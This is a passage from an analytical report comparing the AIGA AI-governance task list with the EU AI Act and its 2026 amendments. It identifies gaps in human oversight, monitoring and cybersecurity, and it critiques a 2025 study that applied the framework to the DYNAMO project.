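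The list has no separate task for suspending a system during an investigation, telling people already harmed by a fault, or correcting past decisions. An organization could include these in its procedures, but it would have to think of them itself. When the alarm goes off at the imaginary bank, the head of consumer lending has detailed instructions for building the alarm but almost none for what to do about the people refused loans since the gap opened.

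## The framework and the EU AI Act, from proposal to law

In the ECIS paper, Mäntymäki and colleagues offer the meta-requirements as a way to help "align operations with the forthcoming European AI Act". In the appendix to the hourglass paper, they go slightly further and write that the framework "supports compliance" with the Act. They had cross-checked each element of the framework with the relevant sections of the proposal available at the time. They never promised that completing all 67 tasks would settle whether an organization complied, and the imaginary bank's lawyers would still have to work that out for its credit-scoring model.

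Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues chose EU law because the EU had been working on AI policy since 2018, and they judged its efforts more developed than US legislation or China's state-led system. They also thought other regions might adopt compatible rules, in which case an organization that followed EU law would be well placed abroad.

The second reason was a forecast, which has had mixed results so far. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the Act covers any provider that puts AI systems on the EU market, which gives it influence well beyond Europe. But Colorado's first AI law named the US government's voluntary framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as grounds for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Regardless of the forecast, EU law was the obvious choice for a Finnish project with Finnish partners.

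### Alignment and compliance

A company complies with the Act by meeting specific duties for a specific system, with evidence that an authority can inspect. The AIGA tasks are less specific. T34, for example, calls for data of "adequate quality", and in many other tasks the organization judges what is acceptable by its own values and risk tolerance. A bank could work through the tasks conscientiously and still use data that a regulator considered inadequate.

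The EU accepts certain technical standards, called harmonised standards, for showing compliance with the Act. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. Following a research framework does not create this presumption. Dhiman warns against treating even an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a substitute for legal conformity, because the certificate concerns how an organization manages AI, while the Act governs particular systems and the companies that supply or use them.

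The cross-check also had a weakness. The researchers describe comparing each element of the framework with the proposal, which can reveal an element that conflicts with the law but can easily miss a legal duty that has no matching element. They may also have checked the proposal against the framework, but the task list names none of the Act's articles, so nobody outside the group can retrace the comparison.

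### What lawmakers changed

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, four months after the group released its task list, and negotiators informally agreed on a compromise text on 9 December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The framework's designers therefore worked from a text that lawmakers kept revising for more than a year.

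The proposal's basic structure survived. The European Commission describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026.
- **High risk:** The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to listed uses, such as sorting CVs and credit scoring, and to AI safety components in regulated products, such as surgical robots.
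- **Transparency risk:** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal or no risk:** Most systems, such as spam filters, fall here, and the Act adds no rules for them.

The recruiting company and the bank in the earlier examples would both have high-risk systems.

The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies use to build their own systems. The final Act added such duties, and they have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must follow rules on transparency and copyright, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks their models could pose.

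The AIGA list has nothing comparable, but few of the organizations it is meant for will train such a model, and they are more likely to build on someone else's. Under the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that builds a high-risk system this way generally needs a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it will get. No AIGA task covers negotiating for that access. The practitioners who commented on the robustness-auditing requirements noticed a similar gap concerning suppliers.

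Lawmakers also added the fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which an organization works out how a system could affect people's rights before using it. Article 27 of the Act requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions. Unlike the proposal, the framework already included a review of fundamental rights, in T42. The group predicted that impacts on fundamental rights, along with health and safety, would "likely be the centerpieces of future regulatory instruments".

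The two assessments have different triggers, though. T42 depends on the system owner's initial assessment, but the bank would have to carry out the legal assessment whatever the owner thought, because credit scoring is on the Act's list. According to Dhiman, no mapping between frameworks can remove this difference between a fixed list and a judgement made in context. In practice, the bank's lawyers should notice the duty when they survey the relevant law (T60).

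### The 2026 amendments

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards, and the European Commission warned that the delay put the 2026 start date at risk. Some countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union therefore postponed the duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

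The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when duties start to apply to listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. No regulator can have judged whether a company that follows the AIGA framework meets these duties, because they do not yet apply to anybody.

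Systems already in use by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank launched its model in November 2027, it could run it for years without meeting the high-risk rules, though equality law would apply from the first day. To show that the model was still exempt, the bank would want records showing that its updates had not significantly changed the design, and the framework's version-control tasks (T9, T14) could provide them.

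Some of the amendments ease companies' obligations. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the 2024 text required them to ensure that this understanding was sufficient. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies that have just outgrown that category, may submit simplified technical documentation.

Another amendment makes the framework's discrimination check (T43) easier to carry out lawfully. To test whether a model treats ethnic groups alike, a company may need data on people's ethnic origin, which data-protection law tightly restricts. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The amended Act extends this exception to organizations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI. They may process the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including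 synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it afterwards.

### Duties and tasks compared

The table compares six duties for high-risk AI systems with the AIGA tasks. The matches and ratings come from an independent comparison of the two texts, not from the group, because the task list does not refer to articles of the Act. "Full" means that the tasks cover the main steps of a duty, but an organization could still carry them out too poorly to comply.

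| Duty in the Act | Nearest AIGA tasks | Cover | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | T3, T19, T40–T48 | Full | Identifying harms and misuse, reducing them, and monitoring what remains |
| Data governance (Article 10) | T31–T39, T43 | Full | Sources, quality, representativeness and bias |
| Transparency (Article 13) | T49–T53 | Partial | User instructions, but no fixed contents for what a supplier must tell its customers |
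| Human oversight (Article 14) | None; T50 is closest | Missing | No task on enabling staff to override or stop the system |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | T12, T13, T65 | Partial | An internal legal assessment, but not the Act's formal procedure |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | T10, T15, T46, T47, T63, T66 | Partial | Monitoring of the organization's own use, but not of its customers' |

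The AIGA framework and the Act match most closely on risk. Article 9 of the Act requires companies to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of the results of later monitoring, and adopt measures in response. The AIGA tasks include each of these steps.

The framework's most serious omission is human oversight. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. T50 lets loan applicants contest a refusal, but this happens after the decision and depends on the applicant. No task covers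 whether the loan officer could disagree with the score or ever did so.

Later changes to the law do not explain this gap, because the 2021 proposal already had an article on human oversight. Mäntymäki had raised the issue in 2022, when he wondered how often people depart from a system's recommendation. An organization could add the override rate to its performance metrics (T8), but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

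How much the gap in conformity assessment matters depends on the system. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote identification by face, can currently require an assessment by an outside body. The bank could assess its own credit model, so T65 would cover much of what it needs to do, provided its lawyers followed the Act's procedure. A medical-device manufacturer must go through the assessment that medical-device law prescribes, often with an outside body, so T65 would help it much less.

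The Act divides duties between providers, which develop or supply systems, and deployers, which use them, but most AIGA tasks treat "the organization" as both. This suits the bank, which builds its own model, but not a software firm whose recruitment model runs at 200 other companies. Article 72 of the Act requires such a firm to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, including data from customers, and the AIGA list has no task for obtaining it. The list also has no task for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and this would be a good basis for revising the framework's monitoring tasks.

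Two duties outside the table, cybersecurity and automatic logging of a system's activity, also have no corresponding task. Under T59, the head of AI connects AI governance with the organization's other governance processes, and an existing IT security team may cover much of the cybersecurity duty. That team may be unfamiliar with attacks specific to AI, such as inserting corrupted examples into training data.

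### The DYNAMO study

This report describes one published attempt by outsiders to apply the framework to the Act, and it involves cybersecurity. In a short 2025 conference paper, Burns and colleagues considered whether the framework could guide DYNAMO, an EU-funded project that provides AI-based tools for cyber threat intelligence and business continuity in sectors such as healthcare, energy and marine transport. They had intended to build their own governance structure, but decided to adapt the AIGA framework after coming across it.

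Their study was desk research based on the AIGA team's publications and the Commission's guidance. They concluded that the task list gave "excellent guidance" for complying with the Act when developing AI algorithms. They described the paper as work in progress and left testing in real settings for later.

That verdict is much stronger than the method can support. Burns and colleagues summarize the framework's eight components and the Act's four risk levels but do not compare individual tasks with individual duties, so they were unlikely to find the gaps in oversight or cybersecurity. They attribute the good fit to the AIGA researchers having "paid particular attention" to the emerging legislation. That phrase comes from the hourglass paper's description of itself, so it is only evidence of what the designers intended.

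Burns and colleagues also class DYNAMO as high-risk because it will operate in critical sectors. The Act's test is narrower because it depends on what a system is for. A tool whose failure could endanger patients might be high-risk, but one that helps IT staff read threat reports is not high-risk merely because it is used in a hospital. Each DYNAMO tool would need to be classified separately to determine which duties applied.

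The DYNAMO team's practical difficulties are more informative than its verdict because they came from the project itself. DYNAMO was early enough in its development for the team to build the tasks into its work, which they counted as an advantage. But each sector needed its own algorithms, and the team could govern those that did not exist yet only in general terms. They expected to do most of the governance "on the fly". This is a limit of a framework organized around individual systems. A project at that stage can appoint a head of AI and start a register, but it cannot trace proxies in data it has not collected or assess a tool's effects on people it has not identified.
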